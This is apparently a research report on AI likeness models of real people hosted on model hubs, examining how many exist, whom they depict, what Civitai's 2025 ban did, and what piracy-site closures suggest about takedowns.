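| AI Act ban on nudifying systems (EU, due from 2 December 2026) | No takedown procedure of its own | Not covered without evidence of a sexual purpose |
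| Online Safety Act (UK, in force) | Only if the file amounts to a criminal offence | Not covered, though she can request erasure under data-protection law |
| Danish copyright amendment (proposed 2025) | Probably not; it concerns the imitations | Probably not covered |
| Civitai's rules | Yes | Prohibited |
| Hugging Face's rules | Yes | Prohibited without her explicit consent |

The woman's best option today is to cite the hub's own rule and, if she is in the EU or Britain, also request erasure. If she lives in the United States and the hub has no such rule, she may have no federal law to cite until someone uses the adapter to make a sexual picture and publishes it. Even then, her notice could get the picture removed but leave the adapter up. Laws and policies can't show whether a hub actually responds to these demands, so finding out requires sending notices and recording what hubs do.

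## How many such models hubs hold and whether victims could find them

A person can send a notice only about a model she has found. At the start of 2025, researchers could easily find about 34,000 likeness models on Civitai because the site's records labelled them. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count since the site banned such models that May. A famous woman who searched Civitai for her own name before the ban would probably have found models of herself, but a private person had a poorer chance. Anyone searching Hugging Face now also has a poorer chance, because many of the repositories holding copies have no description. Much of the abuse of private people seems to come from tools that need only one photograph, so there may be no model of them to find.

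### Counts made before Civitai's ban

Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of all 34,439 Civitai models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded these models 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. A first look suggested that nearly all of them were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people, so the researchers counted every one as a likeness model. The total therefore includes any mistagged models and leaves out models of real people with other tags.

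The pace of uploads jumped in August 2024, when the Flux base model came out, and uploaders added almost 2,400 likeness models that December. The whole collection came from 2,804 accounts. About half had uploaded a single likeness model, while one had uploaded 975.

Downloads were spread widely across the models, averaging about 433 each. The hundred most popular accounted for just under 10% of all downloads, so removing only the best-known files would have done little to reduce them. Downloads are a poor measure of abuse, though, because one user may never open the file and another may make thousands of pictures with it.

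Wagner and Cetinic instead counted adapters on Civitai with the "person of interest" flag. On 19 January 2025, 33,804 of 221,304 adapters had it, or about 15%. The two totals are within 2% of each other, which suggests that neither label was far off. Both teams probably counted mostly the same models, so the totals shouldn't be added together. Both counts miss any model of a real person that has neither the tag nor the flag.

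Hugging Face has no equivalent tag, so Hawkins and colleagues had to read model pages. They took models from both hubs with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, dropped those with few downloads, and judged the remaining 15,349 by their names and descriptions. They found 1,884 likeness models among 10,191 on Civitai, and 197 among 5,158 on Hugging Face. The Hugging Face figure is almost certainly too low for the whole hub, because the sample left out any adapter named only after the person it reproduces.

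### Why a later survey found only 935

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs, including Civitai, Hugging Face and a mirror archive, and found 23,947 text-to-image models that offered something the hubs' own policies prohibit or restrict. About three-quarters offered sexual content, and only 935 were likeness models. Comparing this with the 34,439 can't show that the ban eliminated 97% of likeness models, because the two teams searched so differently.

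Wang and colleagues searched the hubs for 99 keywords taken from the hubs' policies, such as "nudify" and "weapon", with about ten for each category of harm. They kept 42,906 checkpoints and adapters. They then used GPT-5, a large language model, to pick out 28,948 text-to-image models from the titles, tags, descriptions and sample images, and to sort them by type of harm. They kept a label only if it had the highest confidence score. A model therefore counted only if its page made its purpose plain, and a page that gives only an actress's name and a few innocent pictures may match none of the keywords. All seven of the hubs that publish a content policy now prohibit or restrict likeness models, so uploaders have a good reason not to make that purpose plain.

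Wang and colleagues checked their classifier against 500 models that two experts had labelled. It was 90% accurate and caught about 94% of the models the experts had marked as harmful. But all 500 came from the keyword search's results, so the test doesn't measure how many models the search missed. They also report that the classifier tended to overlook real people and copyrighted characters when the page used an alias, an uncommon name or a disguised spelling.

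The date of collection also matters because the data run to 31 May 2026, a year after Civitai's ban. In a note added after the ban to their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) expected the new policy to remove all of the roughly 35,000 models they had counted.

The later survey's method should have raised its total, because it covered eight hubs instead of one and counted each version of a model, and each copy on another hub, separately. The published figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the ban and how much to the method. To find out, someone would have to run the same keyword search on Civitai's records from before the ban. Wang and colleagues call their overall total a lower bound.

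Another search from the same month produced a much larger number. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that in May 2026 they searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven terms often associated with sexual images made without consent, and found over 29,000 models. The terms include "realistic" and "girl", which also appear in the names of many harmless models, and none of the seven is a person's name. They accept that a term in a model's name is no clear sign of what the model is for. The result suggests that the hubs still hold many models suited to making realistic sexual images, but it isn't a count of likeness models.

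| Survey | Where and when | How the researchers selected models | Likeness models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues, by tag | Civitai, to December 2024 | Uploader's "Celebrity" tag | 34,439 |
| Hawkins and colleagues, by hand | Civitai and Hugging Face, to December 2024 | Name of a base model in the title, then human reading | About 2,080 |
| Wagner and Cetinic | Civitai, January 2025 | "Person of interest" flag | 33,804 |
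| Wang and colleagues | Eight hubs, to May 2026 | 99 keywords, then a language model | 935 |
| Kamachee and colleagues | Civitai and Hugging Face, May 2026 | Seven suggestive terms | Unknown, among over 29,000 results |

These surveys don't count every model. Kamachee and colleagues explored more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups for another part of their study, and most offered no way to count the models or videos they held. Researchers have therefore counted models on large public hubs, where searchable records make counting easy. The totals exclude models that people keep on their own computers or share in private groups. All of the surveys also concern pictures or video, so the number of voice models is unknown.

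### Who the models depict

The often-repeated figure that 96% of these models target women comes from the set that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, not from the 34,439 models. The researchers judged gender from the name and found that 2,008 of the 2,083 models in that set depicted women. Models of women also received 98% of the set's Civitai downloads. A similar skew appears among the hundred most downloaded "Celebrity" models, of which 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups.

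Most of the people researchers could identify are well known. Of the hundred most downloaded models, 46 depicted people in film or television, 25 musicians, 14 adult film performers and 13 internet personalities. Many of the most popular models depicted people from China, Korea, Japan, Britain or the United States, according to the press release.

Wagner and Cetinic tried to identify everyone in the flagged collection by giving the cleaned-up titles and the tags to three language models. They kept a person only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both men and women, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. But a language model can identify only people with a public record, so this step would usually exclude a model of an unknown woman. The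 8,243 names are therefore no evidence that models of private people are rare.

Some of the people depicted are not famous. Hawkins and colleagues found 1,165 models tagged "Instagram" or "Insta", at least one of which depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Wang and colleagues found 16 models of specific social media creators whose uploaders said openly that they had trained the models on the creator's posts. In one case the sources included the creator's account on OnlyFans, a subscription site.

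### Could the person depicted find the file?

None of these researchers asked people to search for models of themselves, so the evidence is indirect. It suggests that famous people had the best chance of finding such models on Civitai before the ban. Titles usually included the person's name, so searching for it would have found many of the models. The search could have missed models whose titles disguised the spelling of the name or used the name of a character the actor played, such as "Walter White" for Bryan Cranston.

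The researchers also had advantages that a victim lacks. They could collect a whole site's records and filter them by tag or flag. At the time, uploaders had a reason to label likeness models, because a "Celebrity" tag helped users find them. Under a ban, the same tag makes removal more likely, so anyone who ignores the ban will probably leave it off. A ban may therefore reduce the number of likeness models but make the remaining ones harder for the people they depict to find.

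Models are even harder to find in the Hugging Face repositories that store files for the mirror archive. A repository is a folder of files with its own page. Wang and colleagues traced files from the harmful models in the archive to 942 repositories. Of these, 62.00% had no model card and another 18.47% had an empty one, so 80.47% had no model card describing their contents. About a third held more than 100 model files, and two of them held the same 9,982. A likeness model in such a repository appears in a long list, under whatever file name the uploader gave it. The woman it reproduces could search the hub for her name and get no result, even though the file is public and anyone with the link can download it.

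Wang and colleagues note that Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports and argue that missing descriptions make harmful models less visible to users and moderators. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by checking whether files without descriptions stay up longer. The repositories hold many kinds of harmful models, so the share without a description could differ for likeness models. Hugging Face has a "Not For All Audiences" label that could alert moderators to sexual material, but only 11.68% of the repositories had it, and it wouldn't identify the person depicted.

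Poor documentation is common among harmless models too, so a moderator can't treat it as a warning sign on its own. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training data and 32% specified a licence. A woman who suspects that someone has trained a model on her photographs therefore usually can't find it by checking what training data models disclose. The hub is also very large, with over 2.9 million models in July 2026.

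Even a thorough search of the hubs would miss some places where people can use likeness models. Wang and colleagues found 151 entries for likeness models in the catalogues of two companies that generate images on their own servers for other people's software. Users of that software may never visit a hub or download a file, and the person depicted would have to know that these catalogues exist to find the model there.

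An organisation searching for many people at once would have a better chance. Only 424 accounts had uploaded the archived files in the 942 repositories, so the organisation could watch those accounts if it knew them. It could also open the files or compare them with known copies.

### How much abuse needs a likeness model

Cui, Wu and Zhang (*From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask others to make sexual images of a particular person. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 images and videos as AI-made sexual depictions of real people. Of these, 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities, as did 60.3% of the videos. Their definition of celebrity was broad and included anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform.

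These percentages are shares of items, not of people, and they are uncertain. The software that separated celebrities from others classified 88 of 100 test images correctly. The method also did not check whether the person in a wholly synthetic picture exists, so it would have counted an invented woman as a non-celebrity. The requests on the board are better evidence, because a requester typically attached a photograph of the person. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests, of which 74.8% concerned non-celebrities. They could match a finished image or video to 22.6% of all requests, which is probably an underestimate because the matching depended on recognisable faces.

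Cui and colleagues describe a shift away from celebrities because earlier studies had found that 4.7% of targets were non-celebrities. At least some of the difference must come from where researchers looked, because one marketplace studied earlier accepted only celebrities, while this board accepts requests for anyone.

Most requests on the board concerned private people, but the likeness models shared there were nearly all of famous women. Users posted links to 4,216 models that were still available. Publishers described 1,451 of these as sexual, and 864 of those were adapters for one particular person. The 864 adapters covered 492 people, and 98.6% of the adapters depicted female celebrities. The true number of people is probably higher, because the researchers looked for likenesses only among models that the publisher had described as sexual.

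There is a similar difference in how people made the pictures. Detection software attributed 36.4% of the fully synthetic celebrity images and 18.2% of the non-celebrity ones to SDXL, an open image generator for which hobbyists have made many celebrity adapters. This fits the idea that producers use a likeness model when one already exists and other methods when none does, but it doesn't prove it, because the software identifies only the base model and not any adapter loaded on top of it. Nobody has measured what share of the images came from likeness models.

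### Editing a single photograph

The main alternative is to edit a photograph. An image editor takes the person's appearance from a picture that the user supplies with each request. With inpainting, the generator redraws one region of the photograph, such as the clothes, to match the rest. The face can stay unchanged, so the model never has to learn it. Video generators can similarly produce a clip from a single photograph, used as a reference frame, and a description of what should happen. Most of the videos on the board lasted five to eight seconds.

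So the abuser no longer needs 20 photographs or any training, and the same file works for every victim. Cui and colleagues report that some websites built for the purpose charge as little as six US cents an image. General products can make such images too. Kamachee and colleagues note that people began misusing the image-editing feature of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in late December 2025, and that it produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour at the peak. Grok's weights were not on a public hub, so there was no file to report.

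*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the AI Forensics report that tested nine image editors, also measured what people ask of such tools on Hugging Face. The site hosts small web applications called Spaces, which let visitors run a model in a browser. The researchers set up image-editing Spaces, without presenting them as tools for nudity, and recorded a week of submissions. Every visitor received an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They used a language model that can read images to classify the requests, and checked some of its decisions by hand.

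The paper found that 73% of the requests were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor, and 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph, who was a woman in 95% of these cases. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of all requests, or about 39.

Bouchaud and Semenzin treat the 73% as a lower bound because Spaces that advertise nudity would presumably attract more sexual requests. That is reasonable for those Spaces but may not hold for image editors in general. The researchers recorded nothing that could identify visitors, so they can't say how many people sent the 1,081 requests, and someone who kept getting an error may have tried several wordings. They also couldn't tell how many of the photographs showed real people rather than AI-generated ones. The 3.6% describes only the use of editors, and anyone who wants pictures of an actress can use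 an existing adapter instead, so the share of celebrities among all victims could be much higher.

Still, the audit and the 4chan study both suggest that someone who wants to abuse a private person seldom depends on finding a model of her on a hub. If he uses an editor, there is no model of her to report. The editor's page doesn't mention her, and its weights need not contain anything specific to her. Only the original photograph and the finished picture are specific to her, and both may stay on his computer. If he publishes the picture, she can report it. She could also ask the hub to remove the editor, but the hub would then have to decide whether to withdraw a general tool from all its users, many of whom want to restore old photographs or remove backgrounds.

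Removing likeness models would therefore mainly protect the famous women whom most of the known models depict, and the smaller number of private people for whom someone has trained and shared one. Safeguards in the editors matter more for other private people. Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to review the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. In that review, only 3% of the Spaces checked the output for prohibited material, and none checked the prompt or the photograph.

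## What happened when hubs banned models of real people

On 22 May 2025 Civitai announced that it would delete every model of a real person on the site, whether or not anyone had complained. This is the closest thing to a test of how removal affects the supply of likeness models. By July users had put over 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, perhaps one in seven of those Civitai had held. A mirror archive preserved others. Nobody has established what happened to the rest. Two published figures, 12% and 63%, could be mistaken for survival rates, but neither measures the share of banned models that remained available.

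### From the first rules to the re-uploads

Civitai tightened its rules in two steps, under pressure from payment processors. On 23 April 2025 it banned several kinds of sexual content. Models of real people could stay, but Civitai demonetised them and made them harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

The next day, 24 April, a large batch of Civitai models appeared in a mirror archive. Nearly half of all the harmful models that Wang and colleagues date to April 2025, across eight hubs, entered the archive that day. Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers chose to publish. But the archive's operators or a few volunteers could have imported the whole batch without the developers' involvement. The archive collects descriptions and download links from other hubs,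 and all 8,318 harmful models that the researchers found in it came from elsewhere. If it was a bulk import, the date suggests a reaction to the new rules, though the timing could be a coincidence. The researchers don't report how many models in the batch were likeness models, which Civitai still allowed at that point.

In May some users organised an archiving project on the chat service Discord because they expected Civitai to go further, which it did on 22 May. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) banned all depictions of real people, even innocent ones, and applied to private individuals as well as celebrities. The ban included fan art of a film character with the actor's face, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. Uploaders would keep access to their own files for "a short period of time", and Civitai said it had to complete the change that week.

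Within five days of Civitai announcing its ban on models of real people, Maiberg (2025) reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that searches of the site no longer found them. The Discord group archiving the models had over 100 members by then, but the models had disappeared faster than the archivists expected, and one member said there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up". In a Telegram channel for people who make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), users had urged one another to download as many models as they could, and a prolific producer complained of being badly affected. Maiberg expected the ban to hamper these people significantly, but not for long, because the original uploaders still had their files and could upload them to another hub.

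Tensor.Art, which also lets users share models and generate pictures, was one possible destination, but it stayed open to likeness models for only about seven weeks. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reported that on 11 July the site announced it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic material and depictions of celebrities, also because of payment processors. Nobody seems to have counted the likeness models that moved there during those weeks. Wang and colleagues later found 297 harmful models on Tensor.Art that the site labelled as copies from Civitai, but that number covers every type of harm, and they don't report when the copies arrived.

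The same month, 404 Media found the 5,000 re-uploaded models on Hugging Face. They came from the organised archiving effort, which had sped up after the 22 May announcement. The archivists had moved the models from a hub that had just banned them to Hugging Face, whose rules already prohibited models of real people made without their consent.

### Where the hubs stand in late 2026

Civitai still prohibits likeness models. In May 2025 it said it was working with industry partners on ways to verify consent, which might allow some of these models to return. Its weekly updates from August to November 2026, collected in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), announce no such scheme. They do show that Civitai has improved its removal messages to uploaders, which since August have named the rule the uploader broke and since October have linked to an appeal form for the removed model.

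Since October 2026 Civitai has also refused to publish a model file that is already live on another creator's page, and it takes down copies its scans find. This rule protects creators from having their models passed off as someone else's work. It doesn't stop anyone from uploading a deleted likeness model again, because a deleted model is no longer live. But Civitai evidently compares new files with the ones it holds, so it could also compare them with the files it has removed. Civitai mentions no such check in the updates.

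The company now runs two sites, one of which carries mature material. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's sales page, dates the split to April 2026.

Tensor.Art's temporary restriction appears to have lasted. Wang and colleagues, whose data run to May 2026, list the site among the hubs that prohibit or restrict likeness models.

Hugging Face has removed some of the models that journalists reported, but it still hosted others in 2026. According to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, most of the users the outlet had identified a year earlier still had accounts, though some or all of their files were gone. The site also still hosted tools for making deepfake pornography of some of the best-known women in entertainment. In *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* (September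 2026), Open Measures, which makes tools for tracking harmful content online, mentioned adapters of politicians and celebrities among the files available on Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have since checked how many of the 5,000 re-uploaded models are still there.

The mirror archive was also still working in May 2026. Wang and colleagues found that it publishes no content policy or takedown procedure, so a woman who finds a model of herself there has no rule to cite or form to fill in. She may have more success asking whoever stores the file to remove it, because the archive mostly holds descriptions and links.

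### Two figures that aren't survival rates

Wang and colleagues found 8,318 harmful models in the archive. Of these, 997 (11.99%) had disappeared from Civitai, their original hub, but were still available through the archive. Those 997 are about 17% of the 5,728 harmful models for which the archive lists Civitai as a source.

Cui and colleagues collected working links to models that users had posted on a 4chan board in early 2026, including links in guides that users had shared. Of the 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, about 1,430 (98.7%) had come through a single archive. The researchers report that 63.0% of the models shared through this archive, or roughly 900, had been deleted from their original hub at least once and were still available to download.

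One team found that 12% of the models it studied had been deleted at source, and the other found 63%. The two figures are compatible because the teams studied different models, selected in different ways.

Civitai's rules restrict only some of the models in the larger survey, because Wang and colleagues counted a model as harmful if any one hub's policy restricts what it offers. The biggest group, 17,499 of the 23,947 models across all eight hubs, is for sexualised poses, angles and props. Only three of the seven hubs with a policy restrict these, and Civitai isn't one of them. Many of the 17,499 also offer something that Civitai does restrict, such as explicit sexual detail. Civitai had no such reason to delete the rest, so those are probably still live at the source. Only 935 of the 23,947 were likeness models. In the 4chan set, by contrast, 864 of the 1,451 were adapters that each reproduce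 one particular person, and Civitai had banned that category eight months before the researchers began collecting.

The way people choose links probably widens the gap. Someone sharing a model that is still on Civitai can link to it there, but if the model is gone, the archive may be the only place to link to. If both teams had drawn on the same collection, with 12% of its models deleted at source, users would have to be about twelve times as likely to share a deleted model as a live one for 63% of the shared links to lead to deleted models. The different mix of models surely accounts for some of the gap, but the published figures aren't enough to separate the two causes.

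Neither figure is the share of deleted models that are still available somewhere. Calculating that share requires a count of all deleted models, but both teams started from models that were still available, so they could not have counted any that had vanished completely.

Suppose an archive lists 8,000 models, and the original hub has deleted 1,000 of them. A researcher who studies the archive would report that 12.5% were deleted at source, however many models the hub deleted in total. If the hub deleted 1,250, then 80% of the deleted models survived in the archive. If it deleted 20,000, only 5% did.

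Roughly 15% of Civitai's likeness models survived on Hugging Face, a comparison of the 5,000 models there with the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai at the end of 2024 suggests. The true share could have been lower, since uploaders presumably kept adding models to Civitai until the ban, or higher, because 404 Media relied on a list of known hashes and would have missed any altered files. If the archivists saved the popular models first, the surviving models would account for more than 15% of downloads.

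| Source | Starting point | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 8,318 harmful models of all kinds in a mirror archive, to May 2026 | 997 (11.99%) deleted at source and still available |
| Cui and colleagues | About 1,430 sexual models that 4chan users shared through one archive, early 2026 | 63.0% deleted at source at least once and still available |
| 404 Media, set against the count by Hawkins and colleagues | 34,439 likeness models on Civitai at the end of 2024 | Over 5,000 (about 15%) on Hugging Face in July 2025 |

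A researcher could get a much better estimate from the spreadsheet of deleted Civitai models and hashes that Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media. The spreadsheet is close to a list of what the ban removed, so the researcher could take a random sample from it and search the other hubs and the archive for the same hashes. This would give a minimum for the share of deleted models that have copies elsewhere, because the search would miss altered files and private copies.

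### A few hundred accounts hold many of the copies

The archive depends on other companies' storage, mainly Hugging Face's. Wang and colleagues followed its links to Hugging Face and found 3,820 files from harmful models in the 942 repositories mentioned earlier. Only 424 accounts had uploaded them, an average of nine files each. Three-quarters of the repositories held files from more than one model.

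This is the most encouraging finding for takedown in either study. If somebody reports one file, a Hugging Face moderator can check the account's other uploads instead of waiting for 3,820 notices. Closing a few hundred accounts would break thousands of the archive's links. For comparison, Hawkins and colleagues traced the original likeness models on Civitai to 2,804 accounts.

The archive linked to Hugging Face for 2,099 of its 8,318 harmful models, or about a quarter. Even if Hugging Face deleted all those files, the archive could still send users elsewhere for most of its models. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 997 deleted models depended on Hugging Face. If the share was much higher among those models than in the whole archive, deleting the Hugging Face files would help more than the overall figure suggests.

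The archivists also keep the same 9,982 files in two of the repositories, so if Hugging Face deleted one repository, the files would all stay available until it found the other.

A quick clean-up of those two repositories could also go wrong. Wang and colleagues identified 365 of the 9,982 files as harmful models. Some of the other 9,617 are probably likeness models that their keywords missed, and some are probably harmless styles and cartoon characters. Deleting whole repositories would be fast but would take down an unknown number of lawful files. Checking the files one at a time would avoid this but would take a great deal of work. Hugging Face might reasonably decide that little is lost by deleting a backup of a harmless file if the original is still on Civitai, but that argument is weaker if the original is gone.

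### What changed for people who used the models

Civitai hosted nearly all known likeness models. When it banned them, casual users lost conveniences such as search and sample pictures for these models there. Users had downloaded the models more than half a million times a month on average in the 26 months to December 2024. Those downloads stopped on Civitai, and nobody knows how many moved elsewhere.

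Other hubs may not easily replace Civitai's audience. The harmful models that Wang and colleagues found on Civitai averaged 1,549 downloads each, compared with 699 on Hugging Face and fewer than three on Tensor.Art. These averages cover all types of harm, and people who run models on Tensor.Art's own computers don't need to download them, so the contrast may be exaggerated. The archive's average was 23,023, but it takes its entries from other hubs, and its numbers may include downloads from those hubs.

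Someone who wants a deleted model now has to know that an archive exists, download the file and run it with suitable software and hardware. But Cui and colleagues found two guides on the 4chan board that covered the whole process and required no background in machine learning. In the months after the board closed in May 2026, Open Measures found dozens of guides to AI models and image generation on another 4chan board, some with links to collections of adapters. Most of the guides didn't mention NCII, but the replies regularly included posts from people who wanted to make it.

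The ban didn't end generation on other companies' servers either. The two commercial catalogues offered 3,930 harmful models, and Wang and colleagues traced 1,517 of them to the mirror archive. Users of these catalogues can run models from the archive without downloading anything. The catalogues had no more than 151 likeness models in total, so at most 151 of the 1,517 are likeness models.

People kept making sexual images of famous women. In the 41 days that Cui and colleagues watched the board, about eight months after the ban, users posted roughly 10,700 AI-made sexual images and videos of celebrities. There is no count from the same board before the ban, so we can't tell whether production had fallen. Producers may also have been using adapters they had downloaded before the ban.

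#### Uploads and activity on Civitai

The monthly counts of new harmful models on Civitai by Wang and colleagues aren't evidence about the ban on likeness models, which came nine days before the end of May 2025. The researchers counted 451 new models in April and 446 in May, and conclude that the stricter April policy had little impact. Few of these were probably likeness models, because uploaders had added about five times as many likeness models in December 2024 as the researchers counted for harmful models of every kind in April. The researchers also collected their data retrospectively, so the models that matter here, those Civitai had already deleted, are presumably missing.

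Activity on the site as a whole did fall. *Beyond the Peak*, a Civitai user's analysis from July 2025, compared the number of pictures published in the first four days of that month with the same days in March to June, and found a drop of 12%. Civitai (2025) later reported a larger drop in the number of users buying Buzz, the site's currency for generating images, from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. Civitai blamed this on the loss of card payments, which stopped on 23 May, the day after it announced the ban, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit Card*. On 24 July the site also blocked visitors from the United Kingdom because of the Online Safety Act, according to a notice quoted in *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*. Neither the picture count nor the buyer count separates likeness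 models from everything else that people do on the site.

### Why a notice may work differently from a ban

Civitai's 2025 ban can't be compared with a similar hub that kept its likeness models, because Tensor.Art restricted its own seven weeks later and Hugging Face had a consent rule throughout. Even a hub that changed nothing would have been a poor comparison, because the banned models and their users would have moved there, and any increase on that hub would have been a result of the ban.

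Civitai also gave its users considerable warning. The April rules showed which way the company was heading, and the May announcement promised uploaders extra time with their files. A host that receives a notice can delete the model the same day and tell the uploader afterwards, so nobody else would know in advance which model to save. A ban on a whole category also gives thousands of people a common reason to organise, unlike the removal of a single adapter. For both reasons, fewer copies would probably survive a notice than survived the ban. The archivists' complaint that Civitai moved too fast for them supports this, since it suggests that even a few more days would have let them save more.

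But much of the copying happens before anybody asks for a removal. Wang and colleagues identified only 997 of the 8,318 harmful models in the archive as deleted at the source, so somebody had apparently listed most of them while the originals were still up. Ordinary hubs also copy from each other to fill their catalogues. Including the archive's entries, 9,760 of the 23,947 harmful models were copies made by the hubs themselves, and on one hub 93% of the harmful models were labelled as coming from Civitai. Some developers post the same model on several hubs from the start. The descriptions of 2,093 models linked to a copy on another hub, where users can go if the first copy disappears.

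The woman from the earlier example, whose classmate uploaded an adapter of her, might do better or worse than the actresses whose models Civitai banned. Few people want a model of a stranger, and volunteers have little reason to preserve it. If she finds it soon after the upload and the hub deletes it quickly, there may be no other public copy. But if an automated process has already copied the hub's new files, her obscurity won't help her, and she'll need to send a second notice to a site that may not accept notices. Nobody has measured which outcome is more common, because the studies of deleted models have looked at collections in which nearly everyone is famous.

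## What closing and blocking piracy and deepfake sites achieved

Researchers who study film piracy have the comparison groups that were missing for Civitai's ban, because authorities have closed or blocked pirate sites on known dates and some people or countries relied on those sites far more than others. Their results suggest that closing one site mostly moves its users elsewhere, while closing many at once has a modest effect on behaviour. None of the studies followed the effects for much more than six months. No comparable study of a deepfake site seems to exist.

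### Closing one site

Kino.to was a German website that linked to pirated films and television series. Almost all the files were on other companies' file hosts, which store large files and give the uploader a link to share. German police seized kino.to without warning on 8 June 2011. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) uses the browsing records of 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and Britain for all of 2011. Practically nobody in the other three countries used kino.to, so browsing there gives an idea of what Germans would have done without the seizure.

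Kino.to had received 79% of visits to pirate streaming sites in Germany. After the raid that closed it, its users' piracy fell by 27%, though it should have fallen by at least 79% if they hadn't switched to other pirate sites. Across all the Germans in the sample, piracy fell by 4.5%. The drop was steepest in the first five weeks. About four weeks after the raid, a new site with a similar name opened. By the eighth week, the new site and an older rival each had about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. Aguiar and colleagues found no clear increase in legal viewing. They warn that the next closure might achieve less because no single site dominated any more.

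The seizure also had a side effect. Visits to pirate sites rose by about 35% among 100 Germans who had never used kino.to but clicked on news about the raid. The increase came mainly from those who had read articles that named alternative sites or said users faced no legal risk. The group is small, and people who choose to read about a piracy raid may already be curious about piracy. Still, the result is a reason for hosts and journalists not to say where removed likeness models have moved.

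Britain tried blocking instead. When a court orders a block, internet providers stop connecting their customers to a site, but the site and its files stay online. In May 2012 the largest providers began blocking The Pirate Bay, then Britain's most popular pirate site. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared heavy users of the site with light users, since the block should affect heavy users more. The heavy users went to other pirate sites more often, and some got round the block with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Any rise in legal viewing lasted no more than a month.

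### Closing many sites, or the one that holds the files

British courts ordered larger blocks in the next two years, covering 19 sites in November 2013 and 53 in November 2014. This time legal viewing rose. After the 2013 blocks, people who had used the blocked sites visited paid streaming services 8% more than they otherwise would have. After the 2014 blocks, the increase was 7% to 12%. Danaher and colleagues think this happened because users had to find and learn to trust a new site, which is harder when most of the familiar ones disappear together.

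The 7% to 12% increase was small in absolute terms. The affected users visited paid services only about 2.4 times a month, so it amounts to roughly one extra visit every four to six months. The 2013 result also rests on just ten groups of users, and it fell short of the usual threshold for significance under a stricter statistical test. In 2014 the heavy users also visited the remaining pirate sites less, but some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers had selected them by their visits in the three months before the block. People chosen for an unusually busy period tend to be less busy in the next one. Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of that fall.

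Megaupload was a different kind of target because it held the files. It was one of the world's largest file hosts, with 25 million gigabytes of users' uploads, when the US government shut it down on 19 January 2012. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, obtained weekly figures for digital film sales and rentals from three Hollywood studios in 12 countries. In the month before the closure, under 2% of internet users in the United States had visited Megaupload or its streaming site, compared with 17% in Spain. Sales rose more in countries where more people had used Megaupload, as would be expected if the closure pushed people towards paying. Each extra percentage point of internet users who had visited it was associated with a further 2.5% to 3.3% rise in sales. Overall, the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by an estimated 6.5% to 8.5% over 18 weeks. The same comparison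 a year later, when nothing had closed, showed no such pattern.

The estimate covers only 12 countries, and much of the pattern in sales came from France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico. It also includes the effect of rule changes at other file hosts, which were frightened by the closure. Most of Megaupload's users did not start buying films from these studios. The two sites had about 24 million visitors a month in the 12 countries, while the estimated gain was at most 66,400 sales and rentals a week. Danaher and Smith could not see what the remaining users did, and many may have gone to another file host.

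Danaher and colleagues use this history to distinguish removing files from removing links to them. When Megaupload closed, links to it across the web stopped working, and pirates had to find and upload the films again. After kino.to closed, somebody only had to build a new list of links. On this view, closing a mirror archive that mostly lists links would resemble the kino.to case, and deleting the files it links to on Hugging Face would be closer to the Megaupload case.

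The evidence closest to notice-and-takedown comes from books. A 2016 study by Imke Reimers, which Danaher and colleagues summarise, looked at a company that searched for pirated e-books, made websites take them down and had them removed from search results. Sales of the protected titles rose by 15%. Few people depicted in likeness models have a professional service to do this for them. Danaher and colleagues also cite an experiment in which moving pirate links lower in search results led more people to watch films legally. A host or search engine may therefore be able to reduce a file's use even before anyone deletes it.

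#### A closure in Brazil that complicates the pattern

In November 2015 Brazilian police closed MegafilmesHD, a site with around 60 million visits a month. Like kino.to, it linked to files stored elsewhere, so its closure should mainly have moved users to other sites. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) followed 2,557 Brazilian internet users for three months before and three months after the closure. Those who had used the site visited rival pirate streaming sites 20% more, but they also visited Netflix 6% more and spent 11% more time there.

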